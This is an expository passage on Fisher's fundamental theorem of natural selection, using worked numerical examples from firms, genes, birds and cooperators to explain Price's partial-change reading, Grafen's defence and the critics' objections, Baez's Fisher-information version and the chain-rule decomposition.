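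The square arises for the same reason as it did for the three firms. A wider cost gap moves market shares faster and also increases the saving from each point of share that moves. Replacement time depends only on how fast shares move. The cheaper type's fastest gain is 5 points of market share a year in one case and half a point in the other.

The usual form of Fisher's principle, which uses the variance, overstates how much a wider gap between firms affects how soon one type will displace another. The growth gap and the starting share are enough to predict that. The variance is the right measure for predicting how quickly the industry's average cost will fall.

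A tenfold rise in f, with the cost difference still at 40 pence, would widen the growth gap by the same amount. Replacement would again take 23 years, but the peak speed would rise only tenfold, to 2 pence a year.

### Why a rare superior type hardly moves the average

The earlier example of two firms with costs of £10 and £6 showed that a low-cost firm barely affects the average cost while its market share is tiny. With two types of firm, the average falls at a speed proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the low-cost type's market share. This product peaks at 0.25, when the low-cost type has half the market. At a 1% share it is 0.0099, so the average falls at about 4% of its peak speed. At a 0.1% share, the speed is only 0.4% of the peak.

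Any new way of running a firm, by autonomous AI or otherwise, starts with a small market share. With the 20-point growth gap, the new type's share rises from 1% to 10% in the first twelve years, and mean cost falls by 36 pence of an eventual £4. Mean cost falls by another £1.60 over the next eleven years. Someone tracking only the industry's average cost would see it change little for years and then fall rapidly, although the growth gap stayed the same throughout. The time the new type needs to reach a given share depends on the logarithm of its starting share, so starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds about 11.5 years when the gap is 20 points and 115 years when it is 2 points.

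The smooth formula also leaves out luck, which matters most when a type is rare. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity*, a study of how virus variants spread, describes how the fate of an isolated superior variant depends on chance while it is very rare, after which it grows steadily until it takes over. A new type of firm with only one small company could fail because of a lost customer or a bad lease, however low its costs. The study also finds that the outcome becomes less predictable when several superior variants compete, because an even better one may overtake the first. Over 230 years, that seems almost certain to happen in any industry, so the figure for the 2-point gap is a measure of how weak the pressure is, not a forecast.

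### Growth measured in steps

All the formulas so far treat growth as continuous. Data on firms come in steps, a year or several years long, and for steps the rule is slightly different. Let R be a firm's growth factor, its output at the end of the step divided by its output at the start, and let R̄ be the share-weighted mean. Each firm's new share is its old share times R/R̄, so the new mean growth factor is the old average of R² divided by R̄. The average of R² equals R̄² plus the variance, and therefore

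change in R̄ over one step = Var(R) / R̄

Dividing by R̄ makes the same correction as dividing by one plus the industry's growth rate in Metcalfe and Ramlogan's version of the replicator equation.

Neher and Shraiman say the continuous version is a good approximation when the growth rate times the length of a step is much less than one. If one type of firm doesn't grow and the other grows by 2% once a year, the growing type takes 232 years to go from 1% to half the market, compared with 230 in the continuous version. If it grows by 20% once a year, it takes 25 years instead of 23, because growing by 20% once a year is slightly slower than compounding continuously at 20%.

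The continuous rule can be badly wrong when a single step brings large changes. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a population over 4,000 generations with mutation figures based on influenza, in which a fifth of the offspring in each generation carry a harmful mutation. In the long run, selection and mutation balance, and the continuous rule implies that the variance of growth rates should then equal the average loss from mutation per generation, which is 0.070. In the simulation it was 0.096, more than a third higher. Splitting each generation into ten smaller steps brought the variance down to 0.073, close to the continuous prediction. The researchers' formula for whole generations, which uses growth factors, predicted a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.0351, and both matched the simulation.

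Economists who compare censuses taken many years apart cannot assume that selection kept its initial speed. Suppose a type of firm has unit costs £4 below its rivals', grows 20 percentage points a year faster, and holds 10% of the market. Mean cost is falling by 7.2 pence a year, and at that speed it would fall by 72 pence in ten years. It actually falls by £1.40, because the cheaper type's share rises to 45% over the decade. The step version of the rule gives this figure exactly if R is the growth factor for the whole decade and the change in mean cost is calculated as the covariance of R with unit cost, divided by R̄.

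## What Fisher's theorem states about genes

If every firm's growth rate stays constant, an industry's average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. Fisher's fundamental theorem equates the rate of increase in fitness "of any organism at any time" with its genetic variance in fitness. This looks like the same claim about organisms, and most biologists long read it that way. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, which states that disorder in an isolated system never decreases, and thought his theorem held "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

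Fisher used "fitness" to mean a rate of increase. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives the simplest version, in which an individual's fitness is its birth rate minus its death rate. The average over all individuals is the population's growth rate, so a population with a mean fitness of zero stays the same size.

### The usual reading

Fisher also stated the theorem for "any species", and a species can have a fitness only as an average over its members. Readers therefore took him to mean that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance. On this reading mean fitness would never fall, because a variance cannot be negative. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, call this the standard interpretation and point out that it fits the intuition that selection makes species better adapted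 to their surroundings.

It is true of types that copy themselves exactly and multiply at constant rates, like the firms in the simple model when costs and the price are fixed. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, also consider types that multiply faster as their share of the population grows. Mean fitness still never falls, but by their formula it rises at twice the variance, because the types that gain share also become fitter as they spread. They add that mean fitness can fall in more complex systems.

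Sexual reproduction complicates the theorem because parents pass on genes, not whole combinations of them. According to Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, the standard interpretation holds only if individuals mate at random and the genes show neither dominance nor epistasis. Dominance means that a second copy of a gene variant adds a different amount to fitness than the first. Epistasis means that a variant's effect depends on which variants of other genes the individual carries. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that mean fitness can fall when selection acts on two interacting genes that offspring tend to inherit together.

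Yet Fisher insisted that his theorem was exact, and he set no such conditions. Several geneticists suspected he had meant something deeper, but none could reconstruct it. By 1970, Frank writes, every author except A. W. F. Edwards had abandoned the theorem in the form Fisher intended. Edwards thought that Fisher might be right, but that someone still had to work out what he meant.

### Wright's landscape and Fisher's objections

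The standard interpretation owed much of its appeal to a picture that the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It is a map on which each position stands for a set of gene frequencies, and the height of the ground is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Wright showed that, under some conditions, gene frequencies change at a rate that depends on the slope. Selection then moves a population uphill until it reaches the nearest peak. On the standard interpretation, Fisher's theorem gives the speed of the climb, and Wright still cited it for this purpose in his last paper, in 1988.

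Wright developed the landscape to support a theory about chance. A population on a low peak cannot reach a higher one by selection alone, because it would first have to go downhill. Wright argued that random changes in gene frequency could carry a small, partly isolated group across the valley. Fisher thought evolution did not need small groups for this. In 1950 he and E. B. Ford reported that gene frequencies in a wild population had changed from year to year by more than random sampling could explain. They attributed the changes to fluctuating selection, which affects both large and small populations. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that the role of chance was the main quarrel between the two men, and that Fisher did not think his theorem had any bearing on it.

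Fisher also objected to the landscape itself. In 1941 he complained that Wright's equation represented selection as if the average condition of the species governed it, although selection acts on individuals. In 1958 he denied ever having written about mean fitness in Wright's sense. He wrote that a quantity that selection always raises exists "only in the special and restricted cases" that Wright had considered.

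He also had a simpler, arithmetical objection. Mean fitness is a growth rate, and a population that grew by 1% a year for 2,000 years would end up more than 400 million times its original size. One that shrank steadily would die out. Mean fitness must therefore stay close to zero over long periods, so it cannot keep climbing. Fisher made this argument in the same chapter as the theorem, so it is hard to believe he thought the theorem described the whole change in mean fitness.

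### Mean fitness as a sum over genes

Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, worked out what Fisher had meant. He began by writing mean fitness as a sum over genes.

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The copies may be different variants, called alleles. An individual with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. The average effect of an allele is how much fitness would change, on average, if one copy of it replaced an alternative allele in the population's existing individuals.

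An allele's average effect is not the same as the difference between individuals who have the allele and those who don't. Fisher used the example of human height. Tall people tend to marry tall people, so a person with one allele for tallness probably has others as well. He estimated that the difference in height between people with and without such an allele is therefore about a quarter larger than the allele's average effect.

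Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and B, each with a frequency of one half, and individuals mate at random. Then a quarter of them are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB. The AA individuals increase by 20% a generation, the AB individuals by 10%, and the BB individuals not at all. Replacing a B with an A always adds ten percentage points, so that is the average effect.

Price gives each allele a number, b, which in this example is the fitness that the average effects predict for an individual with that allele only. It is 0.2 for A and 0 for B. If Q is the frequency of an allele, mean fitness is

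M = Σ b Q

or 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.1. With many genes, the sum covers every allele of every gene. The formula still holds when the effects of genes do not simply add up. The b values come from the straight line that best fits individuals' fitness to the alleles they carry, and a best-fitting line always gets the average right.

### Price's split of the change

From one moment to the next, the gene frequencies and the b values may both change. Writing Q′ and b′ for the new values, Price divides the change in mean fitness into two sums:

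dM = Σ b (Q′ − Q) + Σ (b′ − b) Q′

The two sums add up to Σ b′Q′ − Σ b Q, so they account for the whole change.

The sum Σ b (Q′ − Q) is the partial change, which is the change that the new gene frequencies would cause if every average effect stayed the same. Fisher meant this partial change when he wrote of the increase in fitness due to natural selection. The sum Σ (b′ − b) Q′ is the environment change, which comes from changes in the average effects.

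In the example, the frequency of A rises by 0.025 per generation. The partial change is 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005, so selection adds half a percentage point to mean fitness per generation. If the climate also worsens and lowers every individual's growth by one percentage point per generation, both b values fall by 0.01 and the environment change is −0.01. Mean fitness then falls by half a point per generation. The variance of fitness is 0.005, so the standard interpretation is wrong even about the direction of the change, while the partial change exactly equals the variance.

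### Why the partial change equals the additive variance

The proof has three steps. Let m be an individual's fitness and q the share of an allele among that individual's two copies of the gene, which can be 0, ½ or 1. An allele spreads if the individuals who carry more of it have above-average fitness, and the rate is

dQ/dt = Cov(m, q)

This is the covariance rule that gave the change in an industry's mean cost, applied here to an individual's share of A. In the example, AA individuals are 0.1 above the mean in fitness and 0.5 above the mean in their share of A, while BB individuals are equally far below on both. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is the rise in A's frequency used above.

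Now multiply each allele's rate of change by its b value and add up:

Σ b (dQ/dt) = Σ b Cov(m, q) = Cov(m, m̂)

Here m̂ is the sum of b times q for one individual, that is, the fitness one would predict from the individual's alleles. Since the individual's real fitness is m̂ plus a remainder, the last step concerns the remainder. The b values are the ones that predict fitness best, so the remainder cannot be correlated with the prediction. If it were, different b values would predict better. The covariance of m with m̂ is therefore just the variance of m̂, and this is the additive genetic variance, which Price writes as W:

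partial change per unit of time = Var(m̂) = W

The rule for gene frequencies requires a population large enough for random effects to average out, and parents who pass on each of their two copies of a gene equally often. The proof does not require random mating or any particular way for genes to combine, so it is as general as Fisher claimed.

The environment change follows no similar rule, because average effects can shift for any reason, in either direction and by any amount. A textbook note, *Derivation of Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives an exact formula for the change in an allele's frequency but says that the change in mean fitness is generally hard to find, because the fitness of each allele's carriers may change from one generation to the next. Price noticed that the geneticists who had proved that the whole change equals W had mostly assumed the conditions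 that keep the average effects constant.

Price found his best evidence for this reading in Fisher's own words. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher wrote of an increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio", and elsewhere of an increase "produced by Natural Selection". But Fisher usually left such phrases out, had no symbol for the partial change, and used "fitness" for both the mean and the part of its change that selection causes. Price called Fisher's definition of the average effect "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". He also listed many slips and misprints. In the 1958 edition of Fisher's book, an old and a new version of the same argument appear one after the other, probably because the publisher did not know that Fisher wanted the old one deleted.

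### Dominance and gene interaction as environment

Fisher's definition of environment included the other genes in the population as well as the usual climate, food and enemies. He wrote in 1941 that whenever two genes shift in frequency relative to each other, the shift "itself constitutes a change in the environment". This makes sense for a single allele, because the frequencies of other alleles determine which ones it is likely to occur with, and so how much it benefits its carriers.

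Dominance gives the simplest case. Let fitness now mean the number of surviving offspring relative to that of homozygotes, and suppose that AA and BB individuals have a fitness of 1 and AB individuals have a fitness of 1.2. Suppose also that A has a frequency of 20%. If one B becomes an A, the other copy has an 80% chance of being a B, so that the individual changes from BB to AB and gains 0.2. It has a 20% chance of being an A, so that the individual changes from AB to AA and loses 0.2. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12.

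After one generation of selection, the frequency of A is 21.8%. An A is now slightly more likely to be paired with another A, and its average effect has fallen to 0.113. The partial change in mean fitness is 0.00433, but mean fitness rises by only 0.00420. The difference of 0.00013 counts as environmental change, although the weather, food and enemies have not changed. It is small here, but interaction between several genes can have a much larger effect, as in Moran's case, where mean fitness falls.

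Frank defends Fisher against the charge, which Wright encouraged, that he ignored dominance and epistasis. The average effect takes account of both because it averages over the combinations in which an allele actually occurs. Fisher assigns the effect of a change in those combinations to the environment. According to Frank, Fisher had two reasons for this. Parents pass on alleles singly, so the average effect is the part of an allele's contribution that offspring inherit. Selection also acts at each instant under the conditions of that instant, so its contribution must be measured against a fixed standard. In Price's summary, selection always tends to make a species fitter for the conditions that existed a moment earlier.

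### A population with variance and no change

When the frequency of A in the same population rises to one half, a quarter of individuals are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB. Mean fitness is 1.1, and every individual's fitness is 0.1 above or below it, so the total variance in fitness is 0.01. All of this variance is genetic, because only genes make individuals differ in fitness.

The additive variance, however, is zero. Replacing a B with an A is now as likely to lower fitness by 0.2 as to raise it by 0.2, so the average effect is zero. Fitness goes from 1 to 1.2 and back to 1 as the number of A copies rises from zero to two, and the best-fitting line through those values is flat. The line predicts a fitness of 1.1 for everyone, so its predictions have no variance.

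Nothing changes from one generation to the next. Half of the A copies are in AA individuals and half are in AB individuals, so their average fitness is 1.1. The B copies also average 1.1, so neither allele becomes more common. Heterozygotes do leave more offspring, but random mating again produces a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. If individuals copied themselves whole, as a firm does when it expands, AB individuals would take over, and mean fitness would rise by about 0.009 in the first generation.

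This population is at a peak on Wright's landscape because mean fitness is highest when the two alleles are equally common. Wright noted in his 1930 review of Fisher's book that alleles held in balance by opposing selection pressures may add a great deal to the total variance but nothing to genetic variance in Fisher's special sense.

### Crowding

When a species improves, it makes its own environment harder to live in, and Fisher counted this as environmental change too. Frank and Slatkin illustrate this with birds. In many species, birds that lay more eggs have higher fitness and clutch size is partly heritable, yet the average clutch does not grow. Frank and Slatkin use a model by Cooke and colleagues in which the number of eggs depends on the size of a bird's territory, which depends on how aggressive the bird is compared with its neighbours.

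In a simple example, half the birds are timid and lay four eggs, and half are aggressive, hold territories one and a half times as large, and lay six. The mean clutch is five. If offspring take after their parents, 60% of the next generation is aggressive. At the old territory sizes the mean clutch would rise to 5.2. This partial change of 0.2 equals the variance of clutch size, 1, divided by the mean, 5. But the amount of land and the number of birds have not changed, so the average territory is the same size and the mean clutch is still five. Timid birds now lay about 3.8 eggs and aggressive birds about 5.8, because both have more aggressive neighbours. The environment change is −0.2, which exactly cancels the partial change. In much the same way, a fall in the market price caused by firms' own improvements can hold back an industry's growth.

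Frank and Slatkin also consider a version in which the birds become better at raising eggs on each acre. The population then grows until smaller territories bring the mean clutch back to its original size. Selection acts throughout, but it ends up increasing the number of birds rather than the mean clutch.

### Fisher's balance equation

Fisher put selection, a worsening environment and crowding into one equation for the whole change in mean fitness. Rearranged, as Price gives it, it reads

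dM/dt = W − D − M/C

W is the additive genetic variance, which equals the rate at which selection raises mean fitness. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates. Fisher expected D to be positive for most species, because an organism that already fits its surroundings closely has more to lose than to gain from an undirected change in them, and because its enemies and competitors are also improving.

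M/C is the effect of crowding. Grafen explains that Fisher's term corresponds to Gompertz density dependence, in which each individual's growth rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of population size. That logarithm rises at a rate equal to the population's growth rate, M, so crowding lowers mean fitness at a rate proportional to M. This is why the term contains the population's growth rate and not its size. The constant C is a length of time, and the larger it is, the weaker the effect of crowding.

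If W, D and C stay constant, M settles at C(W − D). Suppose W is 0.001 per year squared, D is 0.0008 and C is ten years. Selection then adds 0.1 percentage points to the growth rate every year, and mean fitness settles at 0.002, which is growth of 0.2% a year. At that level, the deteriorating environment lowers the growth rate by 0.08 points a year and crowding lowers it by 0.02, which together cancel the gain from selection. Fisher concluded that any gain from selection beyond the loss from environmental deterioration mainly increases the size of the population. If D were larger than W, the population would shrink.

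The equation strongly supports the partial reading of the theorem. Fisher knew that the total change in mean fitness contained two terms besides the variance, wrote them down a few pages after the theorem, and saw no conflict with it.

Grafen has tested Fisher's equation against a fuller model, in which fitness depends on how close a trait is to an ideal value that moves at a steady speed. The population always lags behind this value. The partial change is proportional to the genetic variance of the trait times the square of the lag, and the deterioration is proportional to the lag times the speed of the ideal value. The lag eventually settles at the size where the two are equal. Mean fitness is then zero, although selection continues.

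The model contains Fisher's three terms and two that he left out. One is a gain from selection against individuals at both extremes of a trait, which narrows the trait's spread. The other is a loss from new mutations, which widen the spread. Because the additive variance omits the first of these, Grafen concludes that the theorem covers only directional selection, which pushes a trait one way. His model assumes a single trait with a normal distribution, and he does not claim that the same balance holds in general.

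### Cooperators and free riders

The partial change and the change in mean fitness can even have opposite signs. This can happen in a population of cooperators and free riders that copy themselves exactly, so that all the variance in their fitness counts as additive. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide benefits worth 3 units, which spread evenly over the whole population. Free riders receive the same benefits but give up nothing.

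Let x be the share of cooperators. Everyone receives 3x, so a free rider has a fitness of 3x, a cooperator has 3x − 1, and the mean is 2x. When half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 0.5 and free riders 1.5. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25.

Free riders are fitter, so they spread. By the replicator equation, the share of cooperators changes at 0.5 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.25 per unit of time, and the share of free riders at +0.25. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* contains a version of Price's split for populations like this one, where each type's fitness may depend on the numbers of every type. The partial change is each type's change in share times its present fitness, added up over the types:

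−0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.25

This equals the variance, as the theorem requires. The environment change is the average change in the types' own fitness. Both types receive 3x, and x is falling at a rate of 0.25, so each type's fitness is falling at a rate of 0.75. Mean fitness therefore changes at a rate of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

The table follows the population for three units of time.

| Time | Share of cooperators | Mean fitness | Partial change (variance) | Environment change | Total change |
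|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.59 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

The partial change is positive throughout the decline. At each moment, a population with slightly fewer cooperators would have a higher mean fitness if the benefits stayed at their present level. But the benefits shrink as the cooperators who provide them disappear, so mean fitness falls at a rate of twice the variance until almost no cooperators are left.

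## Whether Fisher's partial change matters

In the population of cooperators and free riders, the partial change stays positive while mean fitness falls almost to zero. A biologist who knew only the partial change could tell that selection was at work but not that the population's growth was collapsing. Geneticists have argued since Price's paper about how much this matters.

Few mathematical population geneticists now doubt that the theorem is true. Plutynski (2005) defends it in *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, on Fisher's own condition that readers use his terms strictly as he defined them. Grafen describes the consensus in the field as accepting Price's version but doubting that anyone has found a biological use for it. Warren Ewens, who had long accepted the theorem as valid, may since have gone further. According to *A Historical Study on Ronald Aylmer Fisher's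 "Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection"*, he argued in 2024 that it is flawed and should disappear from the scientific literature. The abstract of his 2024 article is milder, calling the theorem "perhaps the most interesting and certainly the most controversial" part of the classical theory.

### The case against

Price thought the theorem was probably the most anyone had so far said correctly about increases in fitness under realistic conditions, but it disappointed him. He disliked how Fisher counted the effects of gene combinations as part of the environment. His more serious complaint was that the standard of fitness shifts as conditions change, so the improvements made by selection need not accumulate. He thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise. He wanted a theorem about fitness measured against a fixed standard, and challenged others to find one.

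Ewens concluded in 1989 that the theorem "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Grafen counts A. W. F. Edwards, who had stood by Fisher when others gave up, among those who see the point of a formula for the total change but are unconvinced that the partial change means much. Ewens and Lessard note that Fisher described the partial change both as the change due to gene frequencies and as the change due to natural selection, and they are unhappy with both descriptions. They also judge the theorem's long-term relevance negatively.

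In the cooperator example, Fisher's method attributes a gain of 0.25 to selection and a loss of 0.75 to the environment. But the environment worsened only because selection favoured the free riders, so one can fairly ask why only the gain should count as selection's effect.

### Grafen's defence

Grafen (2018) replies in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that Fisher's whole purpose was to isolate selection. Fisher's book opens with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution". Darwin had argued that selection improves organisms, and a mathematical version of that argument must separate the effects of selection from everything else that happens to a species. The partial change does this, and it can never be negative because it equals a variance.

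To show that Fisher separated the right part, Grafen proposes a test. A sound measure of selection must be zero when all individuals are equally fit, because there is then no selection. He applies the test to an example from Ewens and Lessard, in which AA, AB and BB individuals have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and initially make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. The table gives the change in mean fitness after one generation, first under random mating and then under self-fertilisation. The last row treats the same three numbers as values of a trait like height, with no differences in fitness.

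| | Random mating | Self-fertilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in mean fitness | +0.0074 | +0.0220 |
| Partial change | +0.0114 | +0.0114 |
| Remainder | −0.0041 | +0.0106 |
| Change in the mean trait without selection | −0.0040 | +0.0100 |

Allele A rises from 40% to 44% under both systems, so selection on the genes and the partial change are the same in both. The total change is three times as large under self-fertilisation, because half the offspring of AB individuals are then AA or BB, in equal numbers, and the average of their values, 1.2 and 0.9, is higher than AB's 1.0. This reshuffling would raise the mean even without selection, as the last row shows, so the total change fails Grafen's test. The partial change passes because it depends only on gene frequencies, which don't change when everyone is equally fit.

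A formula for the total change can also be accurate but give a biologist no information about adaptation. Grafen reruns the example with a population that cannot grow, and measures each individual's fitness relative to the average. Mean fitness is then 1 in every generation, so its total change is zero, although A spreads exactly as before. Frank (2017) makes the same point in general terms in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*. Average relative fitness is always 1, so an equal and opposite term always cancels the gain from selection.

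Grafen's argument is weaker when selection itself changes the fitness of each type. He uses a game in which individuals compete for a resource worth 2.5 offspring. Hawks fight for it and lose 5 offspring if they are beaten, while doves share it with each other and give way to hawks. Everyone also has 5 offspring regardless of the contest. If all are doves, they average 6.25 offspring each. Hawks do better while they are rare, so they spread until they make up half the population, and by then both types average 5.625. Grafen leaves this loss out of selection's effect because a hawk gene spreads according to its present effects, whatever its spread will do to later generations.

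That shows the loss cannot influence selection, but selection could still have caused it. Overfishing can ruin a fishery even though no crew intends to. Grafen is right that an instantaneous measure should leave out later effects, but the sceptics are right that an account of what selection does to a population has to include them.

He has a better answer to Price's complaint about shifting standards. A new competitor or a mutated pathogen changes what counts as good design, so a fixed standard of fitness would misdescribe the biology. He thinks the fixed standard Price wanted may not exist.

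Grafen also values the theorem for the definition of fitness that comes with it. When individuals differ in age, it is unclear how to weigh survival against breeding. Fisher weighed them by reproductive value, the expected contribution of an individual of a given age to the future population. Suppose a newborn bird has a reproductive value of 1 and an adult has 2, in a population of constant size. One adult has an 80% chance of surviving the year and raises one chick, which counts as half because it has two parents. Its expected value at the end of the year is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1, a gain of 5%, so its fitness is 0.05. Another has a 70% chance of surviving and raises 1.2 chicks on average. Its expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 = 2.0, so its fitness is zero, lower than the first bird's because the extra breeding does not make up for the extra risk. This definition is useful even to someone who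 thinks little of the theorem as a statement about populations.

Ewens and Lessard (2019) replied to Grafen in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, and Grafen reports that they remain unconvinced.

### What Grafen's model corrects

In Grafen's 2020 model, a trait lags behind its moving ideal value. Suppose the trait is beak length and an individual's growth rate falls by k/2 times the square of its distance from the ideal. Let L be the distance by which the average bird lags behind the ideal, G the genetic variance of beak length, λ the speed of the ideal, and U the variance that mutation adds each year. With M for mean fitness and C for Fisher's crowding constant, the model gives

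dM/dt = k²L²G − kLλ − M/C + k²G²/2 − kU/2

The first three terms are Fisher's: the additive genetic variance in fitness, the deterioration of the environment, and crowding. Fisher treated the variance and the deterioration as constants when he discussed his equation. In the model both change with the lag, but Grafen finds that the equation keeps its form. The deterioration can even become a gain if the ideal is moving towards the population.

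Fisher left out the last two terms, which are the gain from selection against extreme beaks, k²G²/2, and the loss from mutation, kU/2. The gain arises because selection brings together alleles that lengthen the beak and alleles that shorten it in the same individuals. This can happen without any change in gene frequencies, so the partial change does not include this gain. Grafen concludes that Fisher was "not quite right" to identify additive genetic variance with the effect of selection. In this model, all the genetic variance in fitness raises mean fitness.

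The omission is easy to see when the ideal beak doesn't change and the average beak matches it. Selection would still remove extreme birds as fast as mutation produced them, but the additive variance in fitness would be zero, so a biologist who relied on it would conclude that selection was doing nothing. Grafen's later model also qualifies his earlier claim that the non-additive part of the change is roughly as likely to oppose adaptation as to help it, because the non-additive gain from selection in that model is always positive.

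To test how much we can learn from the variance, let k be 0.01, so that a bird 2 mm from the ideal grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than a perfect one. Let G be 1 mm², U 0.01 mm² a year and L 2 mm. The additive variance in fitness is 0.0001 × 4 × 1 = 0.0004, so selection adds 0.04 percentage points a year to the growth rate. The two new terms cancel at these values. The table shows three populations with this variance, all of constant size at the start.

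| Speed of the ideal, mm a year | Gain from selection, points a year | Loss from environment, points a year | Change in growth rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

A biologist who measured only the variance could not tell whether the population was about to grow, hold steady or shrink. She would also need to know how fast the ideal was moving, which depends on the birds' surroundings.

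A larger variance doesn't mean a population is doing better. If the ideal moves at 0.02 mm a year for a long time, the lag settles at 2 mm and the variance at 0.0004. If it moves twice as fast, the lag settles at 4 mm and the variance at 0.0016. Mean fitness is zero in both cases, but the second population has four times the variance because it is worse adapted, and with C at ten years it ends up 45% smaller than the first.

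Research on predicting evolutionary change supports the same conclusion. In *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix*, Diamant reports analyses by Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther, who found that biologists cannot use the theorem to infer how fast a population will respond to environmental change. Random changes in gene frequency, mutation and environmental fluctuations cause deterioration that the theorem leaves out. Still, Grafen notes a new surge of attempts to measure additive variance in fitness in wild populations, partly because of its place in the theorem. Those measurements help gauge how strongly selection is acting now, but they cannot forecast evolutionary change on their own.

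### The speed of change in composition

In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the mathematician John Baez studies how fast the make-up of a population changes, rather than its mean fitness. He measures this with Fisher information, which Fisher introduced into statistics in 1922. He squares the rate at which each type's share changes, divides by the share, and adds up the results. The square root of the total is the Fisher speed.

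The three firms with unit costs of £8, £10 and £12 make a convenient example. Their market shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and they change by +2.2, +0.5 and −2.7 percentage points a year. The squared Fisher speed is

0.022²/0.2 + 0.005²/0.5 + 0.027²/0.3 = 0.0049

and this is exactly the variance of the three firms' growth rates. The proof takes one line. By the replicator equation, each share changes at s_i (g_i − ḡ), so squaring it and dividing by s_i leaves s_i (g_i − ḡ)², and the sum of these over all types is the variance.

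Dividing by the share makes a change count for more when the type is rare. Suppose one of two types is gaining one percentage point of the population a year. If it has half the population, the squared speed is 0.0004 and the speed is 0.02. If it has 1%, the squared speed is about 0.0101 and the speed is about 0.10, five times as high. The speed is higher because a rare type needs a larger growth advantage to gain the same share. To gain one point a year, a type with half the population must grow 4 percentage points a year faster than its rival, while a type with 1% must grow about 101 percentage points faster.

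The measure gets its name from its link with information. Relative information measures how misinformed someone would be if they relied on the old shares after they had changed. It is the sum, over all types, of the new share times the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. A move from 50% to 51% gives 0.0002, and a move from 1% to 2% gives 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Over a short time t, the relative information is roughly half the squared Fisher speed times t². Baez therefore summarizes his result by saying, loosely, that the rate at which information is updated equals the variance in fitness.

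This version holds even if each type's fitness depends on the numbers of all the others. When half the population cooperates, the shares of cooperators and free riders change at rates of −0.25 and +0.25. The squared speed is 0.0625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.5 = 0.25, which equals the variance in fitness, while mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.5. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change, though not necessarily progress. This answers part of the sceptics' complaint, because the left side of his equation is a complete rate of change, with nothing held fixed.

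However, Baez's result requires types that copy themselves, and sexual individuals do not. In the earlier population where AB individuals were fittest but the mix of genotypes never changed, applying the result to genotypes would give the wrong answer. It is correct for the two alleles, since both had the same average fitness. But the variance is then the variance between alleles, which is not the same as Fisher's additive variance. In the earlier example where each copy of A added ten percentage points to fitness, the squared speed of the gene frequencies is 0.0025, half the additive variance of 0.005.

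Baez also points out that one can rewrite almost any set of equations for changing positive quantities in the form his theorem requires. So the result would hold for bank balances as well as for bacteria, and no experiment on selection could contradict it. A biologist could use the variance to learn how fast the composition of her population was changing at that moment. She would have to look at the types themselves to find out which were gaining, or whether the change benefited the population.

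### The split as an application of the chain rule

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, leaves the theorem as it is and explains why its form is so common. If a quantity is the product of b and x, and both change, then

Δ(bx) = b Δx + x′ Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. This is the chain rule applied to a product. The term b Δx is the change that would have occurred if b had stayed the same, and x′ Δb is what remains. Price's split of mean fitness is this formula summed over all alleles, with average effects for b and gene frequencies for x.

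Economists use the same formula, which they call the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps between groups. Suppose one group earns £5 an hour plus £1 for each year of schooling and averages 14 years, for a mean wage of £19. Another earns £5 plus 80 pence a year and averages 12 years, for a mean of £14.60. At the first group's rate of pay, the two missing years account for £2 of the £4.40 gap. The other £2.40 arises because the second group earns 20 pence less for each of its 12 years. Economists often care most about the £2.40, because it may reflect discrimination, whereas Fisher cared about the equivalent of the £2. Frank concludes that the two analyses use identical mathematics to answer different questions.

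The wage example also shows that the split depends on which group's rate of pay is used. At the second group's rate, schooling accounts for £1.60 and the difference in rates for £2.80. Frank mentions that economists have spent decades on this problem and suggests that biologists can learn from them. In the earlier example of dominance, the partial change over one generation was 0.0043 using the average effects at the start of the generation, but it would be 0.0041 using those at the end. The choice makes no difference for changes over an instant, and Fisher stated the theorem for such changes.

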